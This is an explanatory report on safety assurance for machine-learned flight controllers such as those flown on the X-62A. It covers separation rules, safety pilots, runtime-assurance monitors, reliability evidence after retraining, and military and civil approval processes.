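If the jets do start head-on, NASA's earlier formula for two approaching drones gives the distance at which one of them must begin to turn. For a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, a required miss distance of 1,000 feet and a 4 g turn, an automatic check with a 0.1-second delay has to act when the jets are about 8,200 feet apart. A safety pilot with a three-second delay has to act at 13,300 feet (two and a half miles). Both distances should be larger in practice because an aircraft needs time to roll and build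 up to 4 g.

Breaking a minimum-distance rule is therefore a poor signal for starting a takeover. Shield AI's agent had to stay at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft, but at this closing speed two aircraft close that distance in less than 0.6 seconds. The crew has to plan a path that keeps the required distance and stop the maneuver as soon as the aircraft leaves that path.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) describes two calls that fighter crews already use to stop. A "knock-it-off" call ends the whole exercise when a dangerous situation develops, an unexpected aircraft enters the area or someone loses track of what is happening. Everyone acknowledges, stops maneuvering, separates their flight paths and goes to a safe altitude. A "terminate" call ends a single engagement when, for example, aircraft come within the minimum range without compromising safety.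 Pilots can also signal "terminate" by rocking their wings. An agent that receives neither radio calls nor visual signals would keep fighting, so its safety pilot has to disengage it after either call.

These rules rely on people seeing and talking to each other. The same manual requires crewed aircraft to stay 1,000 feet above or below a remotely piloted aircraft, or five nautical miles to one side, until they have some form of contact with it. Even with both radio and visual contact, they must stay at least 1,000 feet away in every direction. The U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering* prescribes a 500-foot bubble around each aircraft in training and instructs pilots to assume that the other pilot does not see them.

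Pilots need this discipline even when their aircraft are barely moving relative to each other, because having time to react does not help a pilot who fails to notice a drift. Merlin's *Lessons of History* describes a 1966 photography flight in which an F-104 drifted into the wingtip of an XB-70 bomber prototype, killing two people. The F-104's pilot lacked good visual references for judging the distance, and the crews had extended a planned 30 minutes in formation to 45.

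### Automatic checks between aircraft

A monitor that knows where both aircraft are can act at 8,200 feet without first having to detect a problem. Earlier tests did not always give monitors the authority to act. In a 2015 rejoin test called Have Raider, the X-62A, then known as the NF-16D, carried an automatic air collision avoidance system. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system only recorded when it would have acted. The safety pilot was the main protection against a collision.

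In the later Have Leash plan, the automatic filter would do that job. To keep its task simple, the lead aircraft would fly a planned, predictable maneuver in daylight and good weather. The team would start with a computer-generated lead, then use one flown by a person in a simulator, and then a real aircraft. If other traffic came close, the safety pilot would take control until it had gone.

An opponent in a dogfight is hard to predict and may reverse a turn just as the monitor begins to avoid them, so the monitor needs a larger margin or the pilots need to agree on maneuvers that neither will make. Molnar and colleagues simulated collision avoidance on a detailed X-62A model flown by a neural network. It kept the required distance only after they tuned its settings, which is a reason to repeat the test for every new kind of encounter.

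The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built training rules and safety protocols into the software that connected the agents to the X-62A in the dogfights. APL says the software also gave the pilots and the ground team a shared picture of the test, but doesn't say whether breaking a rule would disengage an agent or only alert people.

### Why the other crew needs separate protection

The X-62A's safety trips mainly protect the X-62A itself. An agent could fly a smooth 3 g turn into another jet without reaching any of the trips' limits.

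A trip can reduce the separation between aircraft. Suppose the X-62A is turning away from its opponent at 4 g when a sideslip limit disengages the agent and the turn stops. Two seconds later, the aircraft is about 250 feet from where the other pilot expected it to be. That error may be harmless when the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart, but it is half of a 500-foot bubble. The test team has to allow for such an interruption when choosing the distance between aircraft.

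The other crew also has no switch to disengage the agent. They can only maneuver or make a radio call. If they call, the safety pilot has to hear it and act, which adds a second person's reaction time to the takeover. Before a close pass, both crews need to know which aircraft will go high, which will go low, and what the X-62A is likely to do if its agent disengages.

### What the safety-switch claim covers

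Kohler said test pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Hefron told reporters that pilots never had to take control from the agents in the preceding flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Both statements are about human takeovers, so they don't rule out automatic trips. Neither the Air Force nor DARPA appears to have published how many of those occurred.

The missing count of trips matters because a trip can happen before a pilot has time to touch the switch. A campaign with no human takeovers would be good evidence about the agents if there were also no trips, but if there were thirty, it would be good evidence about the monitor and would mean that the agents often needed it.

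Other official statements only partly fill this gap. The Debrief quotes the Test Pilot School's commandant, Col. James Valpiani, as saying there were "no violations of the training rules". Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) cites a DARPA video that describes the aircraft as never violating human norms for safe flight. The statement about training rules is more useful to the crew of the other F-16 than the switch claim, because those rules include distance from other aircraft. But a trip caused by sideslip or a fast-moving control surface can happen without breaking any training rule.

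The switch claim can also leave out faults that pilots noticed, such as the aggressive closing that led to Shield AI's closure rule. If Hefron's account covers those flights, the pilots didn't interrupt the behavior even though they thought it needed to change.

The sample is also small. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 flights before the dogfights, while Defense One (2024) counts 21 from December 2022 through September 2023, the month of the dogfights. If pilots took over in none of 21 similar flights, the true takeover rate could still be as high as 13 percent per flight, at the 95 percent confidence level. The number of engagements would give a better estimate, but officials have not released it.

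### A fallback that nobody used

On January 19, 1995, an X-31, an experimental jet built to maneuver at extreme angles of attack, crashed while returning to NASA's Dryden center in California. According to Merlin, the pilot could have selected R3, a backup flight control mode, at any time before losing control.

The team had replaced the heated airspeed probe on the aircraft's nose with an unheated one, which iced up and sent bad data to the flight control computer. Control laws generally move the control surfaces further at low speed, where the surfaces have less effect, so a falsely low airspeed reading can make an aircraft respond too strongly. Jeziorski reports in FlightGlobal that the pilot, Karl-Heinz Lang, radioed that his instrument readings were strange. The aircraft then began to pitch up and down more and more and rolled violently, forcing him to eject.

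Lang reportedly did not know that he had no probe heating. Most of the test team did not know either. The cockpit still had a probe heat switch, with no label showing that it did nothing. NASA had sent out a notice about the new probe but had no formal way to confirm that people had received and understood it. Engineers had also seen in simulation that false airspeed could destroy the aircraft, but took no corrective action. Merlin attributes the accident partly to automation bias, because the team relied on the flight control system to warn them of a failure.

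The team had flown with the unheated probe many times without meeting the conditions that made it dangerous, which probably made the danger easier to overlook. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact 24-07* recounts a presentation by a member of the control room team, who said the probe had been in service for 20 months and more than 300 flights. NASA's *X-31 Enhanced Fighter Maneuverability Demonstrator* gives the lost aircraft only 292 flights in total, so the larger figure may include the second X-31.

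To use R3, Lang would have had to suspect the airspeed reading and realize that the control laws depended on it before the oscillations became uncontrollable. A test team can make that decision easier by agreeing on a trigger beforehand. For example, the crew could revert whenever airspeed differs from the expected value by more than 20 knots, and look for the cause afterward. The X-62A's automatic trips make some of these decisions for the crew, but if a false reading also reaches the monitor, the crew might still have to decide, as on the X-31.

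### How trust affects the safety pilot

Safety pilots respond more slowly if they trust the agent enough to relax. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening over about 200 hours of tests in a two-seat light aircraft with software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land. The pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch during takeoff and landing, but moved away in cruise as trust slowly grew. Two pilots and three engineers estimated their trust afterward from recordings, so the resulting trust curves are subjective, but the hand positions are visible on video.

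Their pilots could also distrust the software without good reason. When a test required the aircraft to rock back and forth at increasing speed, they accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, even though they knew the software was more precise. Such a pilot might disengage an agent that was flying safely, which loses a test point but is the less dangerous mistake.

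Automatic protection may make people less ready to take over. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024) compared two autopilots in a simulated surveillance mission, with participants who were not pilots. One followed waypoints and left the person to steer around dangerous ships, while the other avoided the ships itself. The second autopilot led to less damage, but only 44.4 percent of participants gave a passing answer to a question about the situation when using it, compared with 70.3 percent with the simpler one. Near another jet, an automatic check is still worth having because it acts sooner than an alert person could. But the test team shouldn't assume that a safety pilot will stay as alert with the check as without it.

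DARPA's dogfight program studied this problem in flight, using L-29 jet trainers with sensors in the cockpit. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which nine pilots each managed a mission while monitoring an agent in a dogfight. The team recorded where the pilots looked, how hard they were working and when they disengaged the agent. A pilot who seldom checks the agent presumably trusts it, but the team could not yet tell whether that trust was justified or excessive.

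*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between the agent and other tasks. During real combat maneuvers, pilots using the system did better at their other tasks and reported or showed a lower mental workload. They also trusted the agent more, which is an improvement only if the agent is reliable. The agents only appeared to control the aircraft, so the study doesn't establish whether pilots would catch a real agent's mistake sooner.

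Col. Dan Javorsek, then director of the F-35 operational test team, suggested in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022) counting flight hours per disengagement, as developers of self-driving cars count miles. This measure has the same difficulty, because a careless pilot who never takes over would produce an excellent score. To correct for this, a team could also log automatic trips, replay each flight in simulation, and mark the moments when the pilot should have intervened but did not.

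## How much safety evidence survives a software change

Javorsek's measure, flight hours per disengagement, applies only to the version of the controller that flew those hours. Once engineers retrain the network, they have to decide how much the old hours count as evidence about the new version. Accident-free hours are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, even for a controller that never changes.

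### What accident-free hours prove

Suppose a controller causes accidents at a constant rate of *r* per hour. Its chance of flying *T* hours without one is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5 percent when *rT* is about 3. After *T* accident-free hours, a team can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below

3 / *T*

Lockheed Martin says AI flew the X-62A for more than 17 hours in December 2022. Seventeen hours without an accident show only that the accident rate is below about 0.18 per hour, or roughly one every six hours. Showing that the rate is below one per 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 accident-free hours.

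The F-16 has had slightly more than 3 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours over its service life, according to the Air Force Safety Center. A Class A mishap involves a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or damage in the millions of dollars. A controller with 100 times that mishap rate would still have a 95 percent chance of flying 17 hours without one. To show that a controller matches the F-16's record, a team would need about 100,000 hours without a Class A mishap. At two flights a day, each lasting the December 2022 average of 1.4 hours, that would take nearly a century.

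Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar result by Bayesian reasoning, which updates an observer's prior belief with evidence. An observer who begins with no opinion about a program, then watches it run for *t* hours without failure, should give it an even chance of running another *t* hours without failure. To claim much more than that, the observer needs strong grounds for confidence before testing starts.

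### Why a new version cannot simply inherit the hours

Each correction creates a different program, so the latest version has only a short record of its own. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers whether the trend across versions can make up for that. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the failures of successive versions and extrapolate it to the next.

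Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first correction and on 0.08 percent after its sixth. They calculated that even if this rapid improvement continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Testing improves reliability more slowly as it continues, because it first finds the faults that cause failures most often. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

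These models also usually assume that every correction works. A bad correction can add a fault worse than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Strigini call the possible harm "unbounded". They see no way to become confident in a correction except to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

Retraining a network makes this problem worse because it can change behavior that has little to do with the fault that prompted it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that using data from earlier versions to support a reliability claim for learned software is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain what changed inside the model.

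A team's record of safe updates is only weak evidence that its next update will be safe. If an observer starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed *n* times in a row, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 safe versions, the chance that the next one is unsafe is still 1 in 22, or about 4.5 percent.

### How much credit an old record can earn

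If engineers have good reason to think the new version is at least as safe as the old one, throwing away all the old evidence would be wasteful. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them keep some of it. The assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, and the method calculates the worst result consistent with those beliefs and the test data.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply this to a safety system that acts only when needed (each such occasion is a "demand"), such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. In their example, the assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. The table compares their results with those for an observer who ignores the old system and starts by treating every failure probability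 as equally likely.

| Failure-free demands on the new system | Expected chance of failure, worst case with the old record | Expected chance of failure, ignoring the old record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The old system's record helps a great deal at first but stops helping after about 1,000 demands. The worst-case failure rate never falls below 1 in 1,000 because the assessor's beliefs about the old system did not rule out a rate that high.

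Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor who uses their estimate for the old version as a starting point for the new one will get overly optimistic answers, even if they are certain that the new version is better. An improvement might turn a bad system, which testing would soon expose, into a mediocre one that passes the tests.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much a self-driving car's winter runs count as safety evidence in summer. In their example, 1,000 failure-free runs before the change count as about 120 after it. The car's software stays the same, and they leave software updates to future work. Earlier runs would probably count for less after a network is retrained, because engineers can use weather statistics to show that summer roads are easier but have no comparable statistics to show that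 new weights are safer.

For flight control, then, partial credit can shorten a test campaign, but it cannot turn tens of hours into hundreds of thousands.

### What a monitor changes

With runtime assurance, a mistake by the controller causes an accident only if the monitor or the backup also fails. The accident rate is then roughly

*λ*·*q* + *s*

where *λ* is how many times per hour the controller needs stopping, *q* is the chance that the monitor and backup fail when the aircraft needs them, and *s* is the rate of accidents that needless interventions cause. The formula is approximate because it leaves out hazards that the monitor does not watch for, as well as ordinary causes such as engine failure.

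Suppose the controller needs to be stopped once every two hours, so *λ* is 0.5, and the protection fails once in 10,000 demands. The first term is then 5 accidents per 100,000 hours. If the monitor also intervenes needlessly once every ten hours, and one in 10,000 of those interventions causes an accident, *s* adds 1 more. The total of 6 is about twice the F-16's lifetime rate, even though the controller makes a dangerous mistake on most long flights.

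Splitting one very small number into two larger ones helps because engineers can measure one of them, *λ*, quickly and repeat the measurement after every retraining. If a new version needs stopping 10 times in its first 20 hours, *λ* is probably between about 0.25 and 0.9 per hour.

Measuring *q* is much harder. Showing that *q* is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free demands, by the same reasoning as the 3/*T* bound. If demands arose naturally once every two hours, that would take 60,000 flight hours. Most of the demands must therefore come from simulation, where the result also depends on the accuracy of the aircraft model.

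The demands must also differ enough to count as separate tests. Thirty thousand dives from almost the same height and speed are closer to one test than to 30,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examine how assuming test runs are independent can undermine a claim meant to be conservative.

A one in 10,000 chance of failure is also an ambitious claim for software. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British nuclear guideline that ruled out claiming a lower chance of failure on demand for safety-critical software, whatever the evidence.

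To estimate all three quantities, the team needs a record of every time the monitor acted or should have acted. Missed dangers count toward *q*, and false alarms count toward *s*. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that records that don't separate these two kinds of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. They also point out that a self-driving car that brakes and stays safe may not have needed to brake. A recovery in flight may also have been unnecessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if the monitor had not intervened.

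### Why *q* can change when the monitor does not

Changing the controller can change *q* as well as *λ*, even if the monitor stays the same, because *q* is an average over the situations from which the backup has to recover, and the controller determines how often each one occurs. A value of *q* measured with one controller therefore can't be assumed to hold for the next.

Suppose the protection fails once in 20,000 shallow dives but once in 200 fast, inverted ones. If 1 percent of the old controller's dangerous mistakes are inverted dives, *q* is about 1 in 10,000. Engineers then retrain the network, and the protection has to stop it only a fifth as often. The retraining removed most of the shallow dives but introduced a new maneuver that sometimes ends in an inverted dive. Inverted dives are now four times as frequent and make up 20 percent of the dangerous mistakes.

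| Controller | Times it needs stopping per hour (*λ*) | Share of inverted dives | Chance that protection fails (*q*) | *λ*·*q* per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.5 | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| New, as the team expects | 0.1 | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| New, in fact | 0.1 | 20% | about 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

The new controller makes fewer mistakes overall but more of the worst kind, so the accident rate doubles. A team that reused the old *q* would have predicted that the rate would fall to one-fifth.

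Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) saw a similar effect in simulation. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, they trained a driving network in stages alongside a separate safety monitor. They found that improving the network sometimes made the monitor less effective, and that a round of training could make the network's own behavior safer but the vehicle less safe. For the same reason, a falling number of disengagements is weak evidence of safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) accepts extrapolating such trends for planning but argues against basing safety decisions on them.

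A controller can also learn to depend on the monitor, for example by flying right up to the altitude floor. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) warns that training with runtime assurance always risks creating this dependence. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a measure of a simulated quadrotor's deviation from its target tripled when the researchers disabled the protective filter and its training penalty. A dependent controller raises *λ* and may also leave less margin each time it hands over the aircraft.

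There is some evidence, however, that a safety filter can keep working with a controller it was not developed with, at least in tasks much simpler than air combat. *FAITH* (2026) trained a filter, froze it, and then trained a new controller that acted through it. The new controller stayed safe in 99.98 percent of trials in one simulated task and 100 percent in another. But 99.98 percent means 2 failures in 10,000 trials, and a trial is not the same as a demand, so the result cannot establish a *q* as low as the one in the example.

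### Evidence that holds for every controller

Evidence about the monitor carries over to a new controller if it covers every state in which the monitor lets a controller fly. If the protection fails at most once in 10,000 demands even in the worst of those states, *q* cannot exceed 1 in 10,000, whichever states the new controller enters most often. NASA's Brat and Pai (2023) recommend this kind of coverage in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*. They want developers to verify that the recovery function is safe from any viable state in which the monitor might activate it.

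Engineers can sometimes cover a whole range of conditions by testing the worst combination. In the earlier dive formula, the height lost increases with speed, dive angle and delay, and decreases with a harder pull. Suppose the limits allow at most 250 meters per second and 45 degrees, the delay is never more than two seconds, and the aircraft can always pull at least 3 g. The aircraft then loses about 1,220 meters in the worst case. A monitor that leaves that much height for recovery leaves enough for every other dive within these limits, no matter which network started it.

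Testing at the corner covers the physics but not the code. Littlewood and Strigini note that software can fail on one particular combination of inputs and work on all its neighbors, so passing the hardest test is weak evidence that the software will pass easier ones. The range check described earlier, which lets "not a number" through, is an example. Engineers therefore need to prove the code correct or check it exhaustively, which is feasible only if the monitor is simple.

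A proof about a monitor applies only to a model of the aircraft, and an error in such a model caused the load factor overshoot in the Guardrails flights. Reviewers therefore have reason to keep some doubt about a proved monitor, and the more they doubt it, the more testing each new controller needs.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes an argument in which the system's layout leads to a formula simple enough for ordinary arithmetic. In the terms used here, the first part of the accident rate is at most *λ* times the chance that the protection has any dangerous fault. Whether such a fault exists does not depend on which controller is flying, so this bound survives retraining, but it is weak. With a 10 percent chance of such a fault and *λ* at 0.5, the bound is 1 accident in 20 hours.

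Combining the proof with tests gives a far better figure. Littlewood and colleagues review a formula for the worst-case chance of failure when an assessor has some confidence that a system is perfect and then sees it pass a series of tests. If the assessor has 10 percent doubt that the system is perfect, about 400 tests without a failure bring the expected chance of failure down to 1 in 10,000. With 1 percent doubt, about 40 are enough. An assessor who has no proof and starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely would need about 10,000.

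This is the strongest argument for changing a learned controller quickly. A team can test each new version on 400 varied demands in a simulator overnight, and the proof does not have to change. But the stated doubt must account for errors in the aircraft model, the sensors and the code. If a team puts it at 1 percent without good grounds, the result still rests on a guess.

### A short safety case

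A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. For a learned controller on a crewed test aircraft, the main claim might be that this version is safe to fly within a stated envelope, with a safety pilot aboard. The claims below support that main claim.

| Claim | Main evidence | Does retraining reopen it? |
|---|---|---|
| The original flight controls can take over at any time | Separate computers, disengagement tests | No, if the new version cannot affect the takeover |
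| The monitor acts early enough in every state it allows | Proof, checks of the code, worst-case tests | No, if the evidence assumes nothing about the controller |
| The backup can recover from every such state | Proof, simulation, flight tests | No, if the evidence covers every state; yes, if it comes only from the old controller's mistakes |
| The assumptions behind that evidence hold, such as top speed and sensor accuracy | Enforced limits, flight data | Only where the controller can break an assumption |
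| The controller seldom needs stopping | Regression set, flight records | Yes |
| Needless interventions do little harm | Tests of the takeover, intervention records | Partly: their number and timing can change |
| The crew and the test plan cover hazards outside the monitored limits | Hazard analysis, briefing, separation from other aircraft | Yes |
| The files on the aircraft are the ones the team tested | Checksums | Yes |

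After every retraining, a team has to recheck some safety claims, which it can do within hours or days. Most of the claims that took years to support don't need rechecking, but only if the conditions in the last column are met.

Changing the monitor can require more new evidence than replacing the whole network, even if the change only moves a limit by a few hundred feet. For example, raising the altitude floor leaves the network's weights alone, but the safety claims about the monitor and backup have to be checked again. The monitor may also have to override the network more often, because the network was trained with a lower floor.

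### Objections

The quality of the network still matters even if the protection works for any controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues state that engineers need not repeat the verification of the safety mechanism when the primary controller changes, but they also say the mechanism does not replace some confidence in that controller. For example, a network that needs stopping once a minute has a *λ* of 60 per hour. With *q* at 1 in 10,000, the formula gives an accident about every 170 hours.

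Brat and Pai go further and keep every assurance obligation on the monitored function, to guard against unforeseen interactions. They contrast this with the ASTM standard, which allows functions that have not gone through conventional development assurance. The stricter position is hard to meet for a network because nobody yet knows how to satisfy some of those obligations. A test team can reasonably follow ASTM while a safety pilot is aboard, if it still measures *λ* for each version and sets a limit above which it will not fly.

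Safety evidence cannot cover every state in a maneuvering fighter's full flight envelope. A team can reduce the number of states by limiting the network to lower speeds and load factors and setting a higher minimum altitude, as the X-62A's smaller envelope does. Each later extension of the envelope then has to be useful enough to justify gathering the new evidence it requires.

A retrained network may also behave almost exactly like the old one, in which case discarding the old network's flight hours seems excessive. Engineers can test this by feeding the recorded inputs from past flights to both versions and comparing the commands. Close agreement is a fair reason to count some of those hours toward the new version. But in the simulated dogfights of 2020, differences of one part in a million sometimes changed who won, so two versions that agree closely on every recorded input can still produce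 different outcomes in flight.

The example also leaves out the safety trips and the safety pilot, which Hobbs and colleagues count as further protection behind the filter. Suppose the filter misses 1 danger in 100, the trips miss 1 in 100 and the pilot misses 1 in 10. Multiplying these rates gives a combined failure rate of 1 in 100,000 dangers, but this is correct only if the trips' rate was measured on cases the filter missed, and the pilot's on cases both missed. A false airspeed reading could defeat both the filter and the trips and leave the pilot a second to react. In the worst case, the trips and the pilot catch nothing that the filter missed, and the combined failure rate is 1 in 100, the same as for the filter alone.

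Butler and Finelli warn against multiplying failure rates as if the failures were independent. In their example, two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. The true figure could be once in 10 million hours, and a team could test for 100 years without seeing the difference. Separate sensors and separate computers make independence more plausible. To measure it, a team has to make the first layer fail on purpose and count how often the next one handles the failure.

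Neither the Air Force nor DARPA appears to have published *λ*, *q* or *s* for the X-62A, so the values here are illustrative. The formula still helps in deciding what to measure first. With these values, halving the number of needless interventions would prevent 0.5 accidents per 100,000 hours, while halving *q* would prevent 2.5. If a campaign instead showed that the controller needed stopping only once in 100 hours, *λ*·*q* would fall to 0.1 accidents per 100,000 hours, and the monitor's false alarms would become the larger danger.

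## Getting approval, and flying without the safety pilot

Before a learned controller flies, someone with authority has to accept any risk that the evidence doesn't rule out. A US military test needs approval from two review boards and an airworthiness authority. Civil approval is harder to get, because the aircraft will carry passengers who never agreed to take part in a test.

### Who approves a military test

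At the Test Pilot School, a technical board and a safety board review each test plan. The technical board checks that the test points will answer the team's question and that the aircraft will record the right data. The safety board reviews each hazard and how the team will prevent it, then assigns a risk level. The higher the level, the more senior the officer who has to approve the test. Separately, the airworthiness authority decides whether the modified aircraft is safe to fly within stated limits.

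The school's "low risk" rating compares a flight with ordinary F-16 flying. Under the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, risk instead depends on a mishap's severity and probability. Hobbs and Li list the standard's categories, in which a mishap that kills someone or costs at least $10 million is catastrophic, and probabilities run from "frequent" to "improbable". A catastrophic mishap is at least a medium risk in the standard's matrix, even when improbable, so no flight in a crewed fighter could be low risk on that scale.

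MIL-STD-882E also classifies software by how much control it has. The strictest category, "autonomous", applies when nothing independent could step in before a mishap. Adding a monitor that has time to intervene makes the software "semi-autonomous", but if a mishap could be catastrophic, the developer still has to do the same amount of work. The work drops by one step only when redundant, independent protection covers every defined hazard. The developer then no longer has to analyze the code, which would reveal little about a neural network.

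### Mapping a network onto the airworthiness criteria

Military airworthiness reviewers work from MIL-HDBK-516C, a handbook of criteria with suggested ways to show that an aircraft meets each one. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, studied how a neural network behind an optimization-based filter could satisfy it. They found that the handbook implicitly assumes an argument of this form:

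*C* and *V*, therefore *P*

*C* stands for verified properties of the controller, *V* for verified properties of the vehicle, and *P* for the safety properties the aircraft must have. Nobody can fully verify *C* for a complex network. With a filter, the argument becomes

*C*′ and *R* and *V*′, therefore *P*

where *R* stands for verified properties of the filter, and *C*′ and *V*′ are simpler than before. For example, *C*′ might say only that the network's commands arrive on time and in the right format.

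Rowanhill and colleagues reviewed the handbook's sections on system safety and on computers and software, and found only two criteria that a complex network could not practically meet by the usual methods. Criterion 14.3.3 calls for an evaluation showing that the software does not contribute to hazards, and criterion 15.2.3 calls for a plan to verify every function.

For these two criteria, they wrote a structured argument that the filter can always find a safe command and never releases an unsafe one. The argument needs 51 pieces of evidence, mostly mathematics, requirements analysis, simulation and expert review. To support a single barrier function, a developer needs a safety constraint that the authority has approved, a checked model of the aircraft, limits on disturbances such as wind, known control delays, and results for unusual cases.

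Most of this evidence concerns the filter and the aircraft, so retraining the network would not invalidate it. But the argument satisfies 14.3.3 only for hazards the filter can prevent. Rowanhill and colleagues also ran out of time to analyze other important sections, including those on systems and control behavior, which could be the hardest to satisfy with a network that moves a jet abruptly. Their work is a plausible way to satisfy part of the handbook, but they do not report that any authority has accepted it.

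### One approval for many versions

The boards can approve a range of changes in advance. If every retrained network had to go back to both boards, a team could not change it within hours. The Air Force Research Laboratory claimed it could update an agent and fly it within hours without airworthiness problems, which makes most sense if it had advance approval.

The example below uses limits from earlier sections.

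| What the approval fixes | A change the team can make alone | A change that needs a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and limits | New weights | Raising the load factor limit from 4 to 5 g |
| Processor time | A network that finishes within 8 milliseconds | A network that needs 9 |
| Flight conditions | New tactics above 10,000 feet | The same network at 5,000 feet |
| How often the monitor has to stop the controller | Once in three hours | Once in ten minutes, if the ceiling is once an hour |

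The approval also has to specify the tests each new version must pass and who signs for the result. Otherwise, the developer alone decides whether a version is within limits.

Small permitted changes can add up. If a rule allows each version to need stopping up to 10 percent more often than the one before, the rate after ten versions could be 2.6 times the original. The team should therefore compare each version with the one the boards examined, including the kinds of mistakes as well as their number.

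### Civil rules in late 2026

Two regulators and one standards committee are working out how to approve machine learning in civil aircraft. None of them has finished guidance for a flight controller trained with reinforcement learning.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for artificial intelligence in aviation on November 10, 2025. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that they respond to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and were open for comment for three months. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) adds that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. The first set was still a proposal in September 2026, when EASA summarized its work for Asian and Pacific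 regulators (EASA, 2026).

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It settles the details project by project. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the two regulators from the viewpoint of three manufacturers that would have to satisfy both.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target date, with about 1,800 comments on the draft still to resolve. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, now due on December 31.

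| | EASA | FAA | ARP6983 / ED-324 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must learning stop before flight? | Yes, in the guidance applied so far | Yes, for the first approvals | Yes |
| Highest software level at first | C | Starts with low-criticality uses, such as Level D | C |
| Main evidence | Data quality, controlled training, performance on new data, explainability | Measured behavior of the finished model | A controlled process from data to installed model |
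| Can a monitor lower the demands on the network? | Not automatically, though monitors may count as evidence | The first test case got no relief | No stated credit; the hazard assessment sets the level |

EASA's central idea is "learning assurance", meaning planned work to find and correct errors in how a model learned. Developers have to document where the data came from, how they trained the model, and whether the installed version behaves like the trained one. They also have to put a numerical bound on how much worse the model may perform on data it has not seen.

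That evidence suits a network that recognizes runways in labeled photographs better than one that learned to fly in a simulator. A reinforcement-learned controller generates its own training data by acting, so the data's quality depends on the simulator and on which situations the controller happened to enter. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of its AI guidance, the first to cover reinforcement learning. Comments closed on August 12. The joint committee is further behind, and its analysis of what its standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

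In the FAA's first test case, which was deliberately modest, Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A failure would have only a minor effect, so the function is Level D. Collins described the network, the conditions in which it would operate, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on how such evidence could show compliance. This is a precedent for approving a network, but the pilot can ignore a poor altitude recommendation, unlike a command that moves the elevator.

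Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is uneasy about the joint standard's emphasis on process. The agency would rather see measurements of the finished model, including its expected error, the confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. A team that retrains often must repeat these measurements for every version, but a computer can do much of that overnight. Evidence about the training process could carry over between versions, but only while the process stays the same, and changing the reward function changes it.

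### NASA's recommendations to the FAA

The monitor also needs approval. Brat and Pai wrote their recommendations largely to help the FAA and industry develop rules for runtime assurance. They want a monitor to be simpler than the function it watches, possible to verify, and harmless when it is not needed. Developers should assure it to a level that matches the severity of the worst accident it is meant to prevent, and never to a lower level than the monitored function.

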